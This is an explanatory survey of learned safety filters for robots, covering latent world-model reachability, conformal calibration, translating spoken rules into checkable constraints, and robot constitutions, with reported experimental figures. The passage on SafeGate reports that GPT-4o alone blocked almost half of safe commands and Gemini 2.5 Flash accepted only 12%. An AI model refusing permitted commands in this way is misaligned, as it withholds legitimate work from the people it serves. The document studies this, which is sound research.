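In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built such filters for failures that people recognise at once but struggle to describe with a formula. Their main example is a robot arm that must pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. An engineer writing this as a conventional constraint would need the position of every sweet and equations for how a soft bag bends in a gripper.

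Engineers first train a *world model* on recordings of the robot's camera images and actions. One part, the encoder, turns the latest images into a latent state z, a list of numbers whose meanings nobody chooses. Another part predicts the next latent state from z and an action. Training adjusts both parts until the predictions match what happened next in the recordings.

A person then marks the recorded images in which the failure has already happened, such as those with sweets on the table. In a follow-up paper, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) note that judging whether an image shows a failure is far easier than judging how close it is to one.

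The engineers use these labels to train a classifier ℓ(z) that should be positive for safe images and negative for failures. A safe image adds max{0, δ − ℓ(z)} to the training penalty, and a failure adds max{0, δ + ℓ(z)}. With δ = 1, a safe image with a score of 0.3 adds 0.7, while a failure with a score of −2 adds nothing. The latent states with ℓ(z) < 0 form the failure set.

The last step is to find the states from which a spill is unavoidable. If someone yanks up the closed end of the bag, the sweets may be certain to fall before any of them has left it. The value function is almost the same as the delivery robot's:

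*V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of the average V(next z) }.*

This version is less cautious because it uses the average in place of the worst disturbance. Nakamura and colleagues point out that it could use the worst of several predictions instead.

In one experiment the latent state had 544 numbers, far too many for a grid, so the team used reinforcement learning with a discount factor. Training takes place entirely within the world model's predictions, so the robot can learn to avoid spilling sweets without spilling more of them. In operation, the filter checks each proposed action as usual, using the latent state that the world model predicts.

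### From a simulated car to a bag of sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first simulated a car that moves at constant speed and must steer around an obstacle, so that they could compare the method with a known answer. Their filter used images and the car's heading. It misclassified 2.4% of states, compared with 1.9% for a filter trained in the same way on the car's true position and heading. From 250 starting states where escape was possible, it avoided the obstacle 240 times and the other filter 246 times.

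The second task had no simple formula for failure. A simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one test sequence, the classifier marked a failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. The value function was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

The table shows the results of 50 trials for each method. The "risk limit" filters use the same world model and classifier, but estimate the probability of failure and intervene when it exceeds the limit.

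| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a red block | Did not lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk limit of 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk limit of 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter did best, but it still let the robot topple a block in one trial out of five. Although the constraint was formulated as a hard one, the filter only made violations less frequent.

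For the Skittles task, the team recorded 1,300 trajectories with a real robot arm and labelled the images by hand: 1,000 of random movements, 150 in which the robot grasped the bag without spilling, and 150 in which it spilled. They then tested the filter on a controller that had learned, from demonstrations with the opening secretly sealed, to lift the bag by its closed end. Without the filter, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled four times, and three of those spills were a single sweet. The filter did not interfere with a well-trained controller, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

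The same filter worked for Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from two of the three kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer and hold sweets of different weights. Stiffness affected the result, but it did not vary in the training data. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder can match bags that look alike, but the world model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

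The filter also intervened too abruptly. It switched between the controller's action and its own, and often prevented a spill by stopping the lift. This happened partly because the classifier was trained on the labels "failure" and "no failure", so its score jumped at the boundary and gave little warning of approaching danger. The follow-up paper limited how steeply the score could change and also trained the value function on the kinds of action that a task requires. The new filter could then adjust actions gradually, as a control barrier function does. In 60 trials with a controller that sometimes spilled, both filters prevented every spill, but 38% of lifts succeeded with switching and 80% with gradual adjustment.

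### Harm that the camera shows too late

In all these tasks, a camera can detect the failure. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, examined failures that a camera can't detect, or can detect only after the damage is done.

The researchers simulated a vehicle on a circular hot plate. It may warm up, but it must leave the plate before its heat exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. An infrared camera shows the heat directly. In ordinary camera images, the vehicle looks the same at any temperature while it is on the plate, and appears burnt only after it drives off. The researchers trained one filter on ordinary images and another on both ordinary and infrared images.

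The filter with infrared made the vehicle accelerate off the plate in time. The filter with only ordinary images made it stop on the plate, where it overheated. No image showed the burn as long as the vehicle stayed there, so this filter had learned to avoid the visible sign of the failure instead of the failure itself.

A designer who lists temperature as a state variable but has no thermometer at least knows what is missing. When the state is learned from sensor data, any quantity that never shows up in the data is also missing from the state, and nobody may notice. Kim and colleagues therefore wanted a way to check whether a sensor's data contains the information needed for safety.

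Their measure is *mutual information*, the amount by which an observation X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y. Dividing by the original uncertainty H(Y) gives a share between 0 and 1:

*I(Y; X)/H(Y) = 1 − H(Y | X)/H(Y),*

where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing X. Suppose 10% of moments are unsafe, so H(Y) is 0.47 bits. Half of the images look suspicious, and 20% of those are unsafe. The other half are all safe. The remaining uncertainty is half of 0.72 bits, or 0.36, so the images supply only about 23% of the information needed. Yet a classifier that labels every image "safe" is right 90% of the time, which shows how misleading accuracy can be.

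The researchers estimate the share by training a simple classifier on the encoder's output. This gives a lower bound, so a low result may mean that the information is missing or that the classifier couldn't extract it. For the hot plate, the share was 0.18 with the ordinary camera and 0.91 with infrared, although the classifier was right 86% of the time even with ordinary images.

The same thing happened with real equipment. A robot arm held a pan of wax on a hot plate and had to lift it before the wax reached 72°C. With both cameras, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With only the ordinary camera, it failed in 17 of 20.

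The obvious remedy is to install an infrared camera. Kim and colleagues also tried a cheaper one, using infrared images only during training. The world model received ordinary images and was trained to predict what both cameras would show. The filter then lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera on the robot, but it acted earlier than necessary and at less consistent temperatures. The ordinary images still contained little information about the heat, so the extra training could teach the robot that lifting the pan helps, but not how hot the wax was.

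In another experiment, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could detect a spill only when it was too late to prevent it. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only world model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that then caused a spill. When the model also used a touch sensor in the gripper, this happened only once.

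### What conformal calibration guarantees

To fix this for the rice, the researchers adjusted the filter's threshold with *conformal calibration*, a statistical method that works however poor the predictions are. They recorded 50 spills and, for each one, the probability of failure that the model had predicted for the movement that caused it. They set the threshold at the sixth lowest of these probabilities. The filter then allowed a movement only if its predicted probability of failure was below the threshold.

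If the next spill-causing movement comes from the same conditions as the 50 recorded ones, its predicted probability is equally likely to have any rank among the 51. It falls below the threshold only if it ranks among the lowest six, which has a chance of at most 6/51, or about 12%. In general, to let through at most a share δ of hazardous actions, engineers record n such actions and set the threshold at the k-th lowest predicted probability, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down.

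Calibration set the threshold at 0.02 for the camera alone and 0.24 with touch. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, each filter let the robot spill rice seven times, close to the target. With an empty bottle, which is harmless to tilt, the filter with touch allowed the movement in 60% of trials. The camera-only filter allowed it in only 18%, because calibration had made it more cautious to make up for the missing information.

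The guarantee assumes that the recorded hazards and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are independent draws from the same conditions. A bottle with a wider neck could violate that assumption. The guarantee also requires engineers to finalize the model before they look at the calibration data.

The guarantee limits the share of hazardous actions that get through, so how often the robot carries one out also depends on how often the planner proposes one. With δ = 0.02 and one hazardous proposal an hour, the robot carries out a hazardous action about every 50 hours on average. A smaller δ requires more recorded hazards, at least 1/δ − 1. The minimum is 49 for δ = 0.02 and almost a million for δ = 0.000001, so the method cannot be used to prove very high reliability where each recorded example means an injury.

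Finally, the guarantee is an average over all hazards, so a filter can meet it and still let through many hazards of one kind. In the maze experiment described below, one filter let through 1.8% of all hazards but 15% of those caused by a movable block.

### Enough for the task, but not for safety

Better sensors don't help if the encoder discards the facts needed for safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, distinguishes a state that is sufficient for the task from one that is sufficient for safety. Two histories can lead to the same predicted reward yet differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. This matters most for world models trained to predict only rewards and other quantities useful for planning, because their training doesn't require them to keep other facts. A planner using such a model can report no violations because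 the model leaves out the harmful event.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (November 2026), Mootz, Amani and Akhavian measure how cautious a filter must be when its latent state fails to separate safe situations from hazardous ones. They divide the recorded latent states and actions into *cells* of similar states with similar actions. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard.

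The overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that a filter can reject if it makes one decision for each cell and accepts no recorded hazard. Such a filter must reject every cell that contains a recorded hazard, along with any safe actions in that cell, but it can accept all other cells.

Here is an invented example for the delivery robot, with 100 safe actions and 15 hazardous ones:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards | Decision |
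|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap | 50 | 0 | Accept |
| Medium gap | 30 | 1 | Reject |
| Small gap | 15 | 4 | Reject |
| Very small gap | 5 | 10 | Reject |

The overlap is (30 + 15 + 5)/100, or 50%. Suppose the single hazard at a medium gap happened on a wet floor, and all 30 safe actions at that gap happened on a dry one. A latent state that distinguished wet floors from dry ones would split the cell in two. The filter could then accept the 30 safe actions, and the overlap would fall to 20%.

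Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three designs. In the first, engineers train the world model without safety labels and add a classifier afterwards. In the second, the labels also help train the world model. In the third, the world model stays as it is, and a separate encoder learns a second latent state from the safety labels alone.

In the test, a planner pushed a ball through a simulated maze towards a goal. The ball must not touch the walls or a block that was in a different place each time. The system received the ball's position and speed as numbers, but the block appeared only in camera images. All three filters used conformal calibration with δ = 0.02. The researchers also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other.

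| | Classifier added afterwards | Labels in world model's training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions rejected | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

All three encoders received images that showed the block, but the first design's latent state had lost it, and its filter gave the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The separate encoder kept the block. With its filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and far fewer runs ended in a collision. However, 6% of runs with this filter ended with the ball touching a wall, compared with 1% or fewer for the other two.

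When the researchers trained the same small classifier on the true positions and speeds of the ball and block, it rejected 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% when it used the separate encoder's learned state. A learned state can apparently be easier to work with than a correct list of variables, at least for a small classifier in a simple maze.

The overlap depends on the size of the cells. With twice as many cells, it fell to about 85%, 80% and 37%. If the cells were small enough to hold one recorded action each, it would be zero for any encoder. The overlap can therefore be used to compare latent states at the same resolution, but it doesn't measure how many safe actions a real filter will reject. The results also come from a single environment. The calibration used random actions, and its guarantee has not yet been extended to the actions that a planner proposes.

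### When a guarantee carries over to the physical machine

Calibration limits how often a filter fails, but a barrier function is meant to prevent failure altogether. Engineers would therefore like to prove safety for the latent state and conclude that the physical machine is safe too. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (October 2026) work out when this conclusion holds.

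The researchers first show that safety monitoring based on a latent state can fail completely even if the latent model makes perfect predictions. In their example, a cart balances a pole on a track and must not run off either end. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and how fast it is changing, but drops the cart's position and speed. They simulated two runs with the same pole movements but different starting positions and speeds for the cart. The latent states and commands were identical throughout, yet one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other at the opposite end after 9 seconds. No monitor that uses only the latent state and the commands could distinguish the two runs.

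A guarantee is impossible in cases like this because the discarded quantity never affects the latent state, it can grow without limit, and safety keeps getting worse as it grows. If any one of these conditions is absent, a guarantee may be possible. For example, if the discarded quantity does affect the latent state, a program may be able to infer it from how the latent state changes.

Where a guarantee is possible, it needs two safety margins. One covers errors in the latent model's predictions. The other, which the paper calls the *fibre defect*, covers differences between physical states that share a latent state. For each latent state z, choose one physical state as a reference. The defect D(z) is the largest amount by which any other reachable physical state with the same z can be less safe than the reference. If φ(z) is a barrier function on the latent state and h is the true margin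 of safety, then

*h ≥ φ(z) − D(z).*

This requires that φ(z) never overstate the safety of the reference state. The barrier condition must also hold in the latent model, and both the prediction error and the defect must have known limits. Suppose prediction errors can reduce the distance by up to 0.1 metres and the defect is at most 0.3 metres. The filter must then keep φ at 0.4 metres or more, so that even if prediction errors lower it to 0.3 and the defect accounts for the rest, the true distance stays at or above zero. The engineer must check that the machine's controls are strong enough to enforce this stricter limit.

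The defect stays finite if the discarded motion dies down by itself and outside influences on it are limited. Water sloshing in a carried cup could be of this kind, but the position of the cart is not. According to the paper, for linear systems under some technical conditions, the guarantee carries over with a finite margin if and only if safety doesn't depend on any hidden motion that fails to die down.

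A finite margin can still be too large to be useful. Suppose the latent state of the vehicle on the hot plate contained only what the ordinary camera shows at that moment. The vehicle's heat could then be anything from 0 to 1, and guaranteeing safety would mean treating every moment on the plate as a possible failure.

The researchers estimated both margins for 60 small encoders of the cart and pole. They trained half of the encoders with the additional goal of keeping the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. This reduced the typical defect from 0.80 to 0.03, on a scale where 1 is the margin at the centre of the track. The estimated guarantee covered some usable stretch of track for 29 of those 30 encoders and for none of the others. The researchers could not identify the good encoders from prediction error, so testing a world model only on prediction error can miss the problem.

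However, these encoders received the true physical state as input, and the estimates are not proofs because they came from sampled runs. To reduce the defect, the designers also had to know that the cart's position mattered, the kind of knowledge that learned states were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Changing the failure set with a picture

In the filters described so far, the failure set is fixed during training. But a robot that sweeps candy across a table may have to keep it away from one corner today and gather it there tomorrow. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user change the failure set by supplying an image of the unwanted outcome.

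The encoder turns the image into a latent state z_c. A second network, trained on examples of how similar two situations are, measures the similarity between z_c and the robot's current latent state. The failure set contains all states whose similarity to z_c is above a threshold. Conformal calibration sets this threshold from pairs of images that people would say show the same failure.

The value function takes two inputs, the current state and the state to avoid. During training, any recorded image can serve as the state to avoid, so the filter learns to avoid many outcomes. Supplying a new image then changes the constraint without retraining.

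In simulation, a car had to avoid whichever place an image showed. It succeeded from 92% of starting states, about the same as with a filter trained for one fixed place (91%). The filter classified 8% of unsafe states as safe when it used the network that measures similarity, compared with 48% when it used the world model's own latent states. Calibration let the researchers adjust how far the car stayed from the place shown.

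In a test on a real table, a person steered the robot's brush while AnySafe kept the sweets out of the forbidden area. The researchers compared AnySafe with three filters, each trained for one fixed area. When an image showed a forbidden area between two of those fixed areas, only AnySafe detected the danger.

The method works only with images like those in the training data, and it needs detailed labels. For the table, the labels came from the objects' positions. The robot therefore learns from an image where the sweets must not go, but not why. If a user showed it an image of chocolate on a laptop, a filter trained this way would protect that spot on the table, but not the laptop after someone moved it. Many such rules are easier to state in words.

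### Sensors, examples and labels

A learned state removes the need to name the variables in advance, but someone still has to choose the sensors. The infrared camera was decisive with the wax because the researchers already suspected that heat was the problem. Mutual information can show that a camera misses overheating only if the labels record overheating, and those labels came from the infrared images.

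The training data must also include some unsafe behaviour because, as Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge, their filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict. Researchers can easily spill 150 bags of sweets to collect examples, but they can't scald children or cause allergic reactions. Using dummies or simulations instead means deciding beforehand which features of the real accident to reproduce.

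A labeller has to recognise the harm in what the sensors recorded. This is easy when sweets are lying on a table. With the peanuts or with the blanket on the heater, the labeller needs information that isn't in the image.

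## Can rules be given in ordinary language and translated into constraints?

The host of a dinner party can tell a household robot something its cameras don't show: "Anna is allergic to nuts, so don't give her anything with nuts in it." This rule covers dishes that nobody has listed, and the host can give it without knowing what a state variable is.

To obey, the robot needs a *translation* of the sentence into a constraint that a program can check, such as

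*□ ¬(served(x, Anna) ∧ contains_nuts(x)).*

It also needs *grounding*, which means using sensor data to decide whether each term in the constraint is currently true. The robot has to recognise Anna and work out whether the brown sauce in front of it is gravy or satay.

Either step can fail on its own. The translation is wrong if "nuts" leaves out peanuts, which botanists class as legumes, or if "served" covers handing Anna a plate but not leaving a bowl within her reach. Even if the formula is correct, the robot can mistake the satay for gravy. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the errors are independent, both succeed about 90% of the time.

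In an early attempt in 2009, Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described an *ethical governor* for armed robots. It compares each proposed attack with constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if it violates one. People wrote the constraints in logical form, including one that forbids attacks on targets close to a cultural landmark. The governor also needed facts as input, such as whether the target was a legitimate military one and whether a landmark or civilians were nearby. If one of these facts was wrong, the governor could still approve an unlawful attack, even if its logic was correct.

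### A cube and a forbidden cell

In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) cite the governor as a forerunner and measure how much can go wrong in each step. In their simulation, a robot arm pushes a 9-centimetre cube across a 3 × 3 grid of cells, each 13.3 centimetres wide. The cube starts in one of the eight outer cells and must reach the opposite one. The direct route crosses the centre cell, which is off limits.

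The researchers wrote the rules in *defeasible deontic logic*. "Deontic" means that the logic has symbols for obligation (O) and permission (P). "Defeasible" means that a rule can give way to a stronger one, as "no entry" gives way to "except for residents". Three of the rules show how this works:

- **cube ⇒_O ¬in_centre.** The cube must stay out of the centre.
- **green sign ⇒_P in_centre.** If the sign is green, the cube may enter the centre. This rule overrides the first.
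- **cube ⇒_O ¬in_centre ⊗ exit_centre.** The cube must stay out of the centre, but if it is there anyway, it must leave.

The third rule specifies what to do after a violation, which an invariant such as "the cube is never in the centre" does not. Real laws contain many duties of this kind, such as a driver's duty to stop after hitting someone.

The sign is yellow at the start of the run, which means the robot must first push the cube to a check-in cell. If the cube has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green. Otherwise it turns red, and the robot must stop moving.

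The planner chooses a push by searching sequences of up to three pushes. A learned world model predicts the latent state after each push, and small networks called *probes* estimate the cube's position from that state. The rule-following agent discards every push that the probes estimate would put the cube in a forbidden cell.

Each agent made 400 runs. One that ignored the rules reached the goal almost every time but complied in only about 11% of runs. The rule-following agent complied in 64.7% and reached the goal in 66.2%. When it had the chance to enter the centre, it did so 7.4% of the time if the sign forbade entry and 53.5% of the time if the sign allowed it.

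Most of the remaining violations came from grounding. When the same agent used the cube's true position instead of an estimate, it complied in 93% of runs. The estimates were off by 3.1 centimetres on average, while a cube in the middle of its cell has about 2 centimetres to spare on each side. In the worst 1% of pushes, the error was at least 19 centimetres, which is more than the width of a cell.

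Grounding errors also made the robot correct violations that had not happened. The duty to leave the centre came into force 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre. The compliance rate doesn't reflect these needless corrections.

When the planner added a safety margin by treating the cube as extending 4 centimetres further than it does, compliance rose to 88.7% and the robot reached the goal more often. However, that margin is too small to cover an error of 19 centimetres.

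People can change explicit rules while the robot is working, which is an advantage. In another test, the researchers added a rule during each run requiring the cube to return to its starting cell. In 152 of 400 runs, the cube was in the centre when they added the rule, usually with a permission that the change revoked. In 114 of those 152 runs, it was out by the next step because of the duty to leave. The system also logs the rule and the facts behind each decision, so an investigator can tell whether faulty reasoning or faulty perception caused a violation.

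### One rule, four readings

Even a rule as simple as "The cube must stay out of the centre cell" must be made more exact before a program can test it. The rule could apply to every corner of the cube or only to its midpoint, and either throughout the cube's path or only where the cube comes to rest. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under all four combinations, counting only violations of this rule. The table shows the share of runs that complied. The agent in the middle column may break the rule, but its planner treats each violation as equivalent to losing 6.7 centimetres of progress.

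| What counts as being in the centre | Ignores the rules | Pays for violations | Follows the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any part of the cube, at any time | 11.3% | 44.8% | 65.5% |
| Any part of the cube, at rest | 13.0% | 49.7% | 83.3% |
| The cube's midpoint, at any time | 13.8% | 55.7% | 94.8% |
| The cube's midpoint, at rest | 35.2% | 68.0% | 97.8% |

The rule-following agent behaves the same way in every row, but its compliance ranges from 65.5% to 97.8%. The agent penalized for violations scores higher under the most lenient reading than the rule-following agent does under the strictest. Compliance rates from two manufacturers would therefore mean little unless both used the same test.

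The right reading depends on the rule's purpose, which its wording doesn't state. If the centre cell is freshly painted, any corner of the cube can smudge it, but if the cell is a hole, the cube falls in only when its midpoint crosses the edge. Waldner and colleagues point out that a legislator would not notice the different readings, which appear only when someone builds the system. They recommend publishing each rule with the exact test its drafters had in mind.

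### Translating spoken commands

In the grid experiment, people wrote the formulas by hand for one small world. A household robot would have to produce its own formulas from whatever its owner asks for. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that divides this work between a language model and a conventional program.

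Suppose someone tells the robot to bring hot coffee to their daughter. The language model checks the action, the surroundings and what is known about the recipient for hazards. It also lists missing facts, such as the daughter's age. SafeGate then matches each hazard with a template that people wrote in advance, based on an international standard for personal care robots. The template supplies invariants, *guards* that must hold before a particular action, and *abort conditions* that make the robot stop.

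The program then follows fixed rules. It rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, and asks a question if a critical fact is missing. If the language model finds a hazard with no template, the program asks the user to write the template. This can prevent an accident when the list of templates is incomplete, but only if the language model notices the hazard.

The team tested SafeGate on 230 written commands. SELP and RoboGuard are earlier systems that check a robot's plans against constraints.

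| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate, using GPT-4o | 92.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% |

The structure helped, since GPT-4o by itself blocked almost half of the safe commands. However, the test contained only 100 unsafe commands, so accepting none of them is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 3%. The same team compiled the commands and wrote the first templates, so the two may fit each other unusually well.

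SafeGate did worse on ambiguous commands, such as one to bring someone a bottle whose contents are unknown. The correct response was to ask for more information, but Obi and colleagues report that SafeGate did so for only 28.3% of these commands, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o alone.

### Filters that take a sentence as input

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a filter that receives the constraint as text instead of a formula. It works like the latent safety filters described earlier, except that the encoder combines the text with the camera images and the robot's joint data. The same scene can therefore have different safety values for different constraints. With the arm close to a wine bottle, the value should be low for "avoid the wine bottle" and high for "avoid the milk box". If the value of a proposed action is too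 low, the filter samples alternatives and, from those that are safe enough, picks the one closest to the proposal.

The researchers simulated three kinds of task. In two, a robot arm had to place a block or wipe up dirt without hitting the objects named in the sentence, which could be a milk box, a wine bottle or a book. In the third, it had to stack coloured blocks in a set order, and each sentence named the next block to grasp. The unfiltered controller did not take the constraints into account.

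The last column shows a version of the filter that received exact object positions and a numerical code for the constraint instead of images and text.

| Task and measure | No filter | Images and text | Exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a block: runs with a forbidden collision | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Placing a block: success | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| Wiping: runs with a forbidden collision | 84% | 72% | 48% |
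| Wiping: dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 9% |
| Stacking three blocks: correct order | 0% | 80% | 82% |
| Stacking four blocks: correct order | 0% | 64% | 94% |

The filter reduced violations, but the arm still hit a forbidden object in almost half the runs of the first task, and in the second the arm removed hardly any dirt. Collisions were common even with exact positions, so perception was only part of the problem. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter doesn't guarantee compliance.

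The filter did respond to the words, though. In scenes with two objects, the researchers steered the arm towards one of them. In the block-placing task, the arm touched that object in 26% of runs when the sentence named it and in 74% when it didn't. With objects that weren't in the filter's training data, such as a moka pot, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the wording made much less difference.

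New colours made little difference to how often the arm stacked three blocks in the right order, but with four blocks the share of correct runs fell from 64% to 44%. When the sentence asked for a cube and the only block of that colour was a cylinder, the arm still followed the intended order in 64% of runs, though whether it should have depends on what the user meant.

The researchers used exact distances from the simulator to label failures when training the filter. A real kitchen doesn't provide those distances, so they tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could identify failures instead. They gave eleven models 250 images in which the robot had disturbed a forbidden object and 250 in which it had not.

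Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was the most accurate overall, recognising 95.2% of the harmless images but only 56.4% of the failures. GPT-5.5 was next, with 91.2% and 52.8%. RoboBrain2.0-32B recognised 85.6% of the failures but also classified nearly two thirds of the harmless images as failures. Five of the eleven models missed more than 90% of the failures, and two of those classified every image as harmless.

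False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in this test, where half of the images showed failures. If only 1% of images showed failures, about eight of every nine alarms from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 would be false. Tabbara and colleagues conclude that these models may help label training data but are not reliable enough to define the failure set of a working filter.

### Rules inferred from the surroundings

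All these methods need someone to state the rule or ask for the task that raises the hazard. CORE, the walking-robot system mentioned earlier, instead infers rules from its camera images. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) give it only a general guideline, such as to follow pedestrian social norms. A vision-language model then describes safe and unsafe areas using the spatial terms ON, NEAR, AROUND and BETWEEN. For example, it can mark the area AROUND a wet-floor sign or BETWEEN traffic cones as unsafe.

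A second network finds the sign or the cones in the image, and a depth camera places them on a map. CORE then uses the distance to the edge of the safe area as a control barrier function. This last step is ordinary safety engineering, but the failure set comes from a model's interpretation of the scene.

The team ran 60 simulated trials in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In half of them, the planned route led into danger, for instance by going close to a forklift or past a line of cones.

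| Filter | Dangerous routes prevented | Harmless routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids obstacles only | 0% | 100% |
| Rules written before the robot saw the site | 16.6% | 93.3% |
| CORE | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| Correct rules supplied by people | 96.6% | 100% |

This is strong evidence that looking at the scene matters, because the second filter also used a language model but had to write its rules in advance. On a real four-legged robot, CORE blocked 13 of 15 dangerous routes and allowed 13 of 15 harmless ones.

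In two of the simulated trials, the model detected the hazard too late. The model takes about 4 seconds to process an image, and a robot moving at half a metre per second travels 2 metres in that time.

Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that at least 90% of trajectories will be safe if the model detects hazards as reliably as they assume. They based that assumption on a test with 100 images, in which the model predicted 85% of the unsafe areas correctly. Seeing a hazard more than once makes the model less likely to miss it, and if errors were independent, it would miss the same hazard twice in a row only about 2% of the time. But a sign that is hard to recognise in one image is often hard to recognise in the next, so the proof allows for this. It also reserves a third of the permitted risk for surroundings in which the model can't detect the hazard at all. Even if every assumption holds,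 a robot that makes 100 trips a day could enter a dangerous area on ten of them.

*CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases where a robot is unsure what an object is, which happens often. The robot must keep a different distance from each kind of object, such as 50 centimetres from a table and 30 from a shower. When several labels are plausible, it considers all of them and uses the largest distance that any of them requires.

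A threshold determines how many labels the robot keeps. After a short delay, a slower but more accurate model, or a person, supplies the correct labels, and the robot updates a number α that controls the threshold:

*new α = α + γ(0.1 − miss).*

Here "miss" is 1 if the robot left out the correct label for at least one nearby object, and 0 otherwise. A lower α makes the robot keep more labels. With γ = 0.05, each miss lowers α by 0.045 and each success raises it by 0.005, so the changes balance when one step in ten is a miss. The long-run miss rate therefore approaches 10% even if the surroundings keep changing. If α starts at 0.1, the average miss rate is within one percentage point of the 10% target after 1,900 steps.

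This calculation compares the current threshold with labels from a few moments ago. The guarantee for the robot's present surroundings is weaker because it has extra terms for how much the scene can change during the delay and how similar successive scenes are.

The researchers simulated 2,195 trips through homes and ended a trip whenever the robot came too close to an object.

| Method | Came too close | Reached every target |
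|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance only | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Distance for the most likely label | 13.1% | 18.4% |
| CoSMO | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Largest distance from every object | 8.9% | 8.7% |

The simple worst-case rule in the last row had the fewest violations and needed no labels. CoSMO's robot reached more targets, but it still failed on most trips. In 30 trials with a real robot, the most likely label was correct 58% of the time, while the set of plausible labels contained the correct one 90.7% of the time. The robot still came too close to something in five trials.

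The guarantee applies only after the expert has identified a hazard. Until then, the robot adds no extra distance and relies on ordinary obstacle avoidance. The expert must also supply the correct distance for each kind of object. Wang and colleagues' method lets the list of hazards be extended while the robot is working, but a reliable person or system still has to recognise each new hazard.

### Robot constitutions

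Google DeepMind has tried giving robots long lists of rules in plain English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls such a list a *constitution*. Developers add it to the prompt of a vision-language model, which judges whether an instruction violates any rule. Translation and grounding both happen inside the model because there is no separate formula.

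The researchers generated many of the rules automatically from ordinary photographs of homes and offices. One model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and another edited the photograph. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones. A picture with a chainsaw led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

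They also built a set of test questions, the ASIMOV benchmark, partly from reports of injuries treated in US hospitals. The 2023 reports alone cover more than 338,000 cases, including a man who burned himself on a flat iron and a girl whose mother gave her dye instead of medicine. Injury reports are a good way to find hazards that a designer might overlook, but they can't reveal injuries that only robots would cause. Rules generated from the pictures also improved answers to the questions about injuries, so they helped beyond the scenes they came from.

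A language model improves a rule by looking for a situation where following it would be wrong, rewriting the rule, and repeating the process. For example, Asimov's rule against injuring people would forbid life-saving surgery, so the model adds the idea of minimising harm. These amendments raised one constitution's agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. But after ten rounds, the rules tend to be general and wordy. A program could use speed and distance to check a rule against swinging an arm quickly near a person, whereas a rule to "minimise harm" leaves almost all the judgement to the model.

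The best result was 84.3% agreement with people. Some of the disagreements may concern manners or taste, because the labels record whether an instruction is undesirable, not only whether it is dangerous. Sermanet and colleagues warn against using these constitutions where a robot needs safety guarantees.

A second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, followed later in 2025. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), it added videos and questions about the physical limits of particular robots. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) found a gap between models' performance on text and on images or video, which suggests that grounding is a weakness here too. The main result, as summarised in *ARC* (2026), is that every leading model of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, violated constraints in at least 30% of cases when it had to consider a robot's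 limits, physics and images together.

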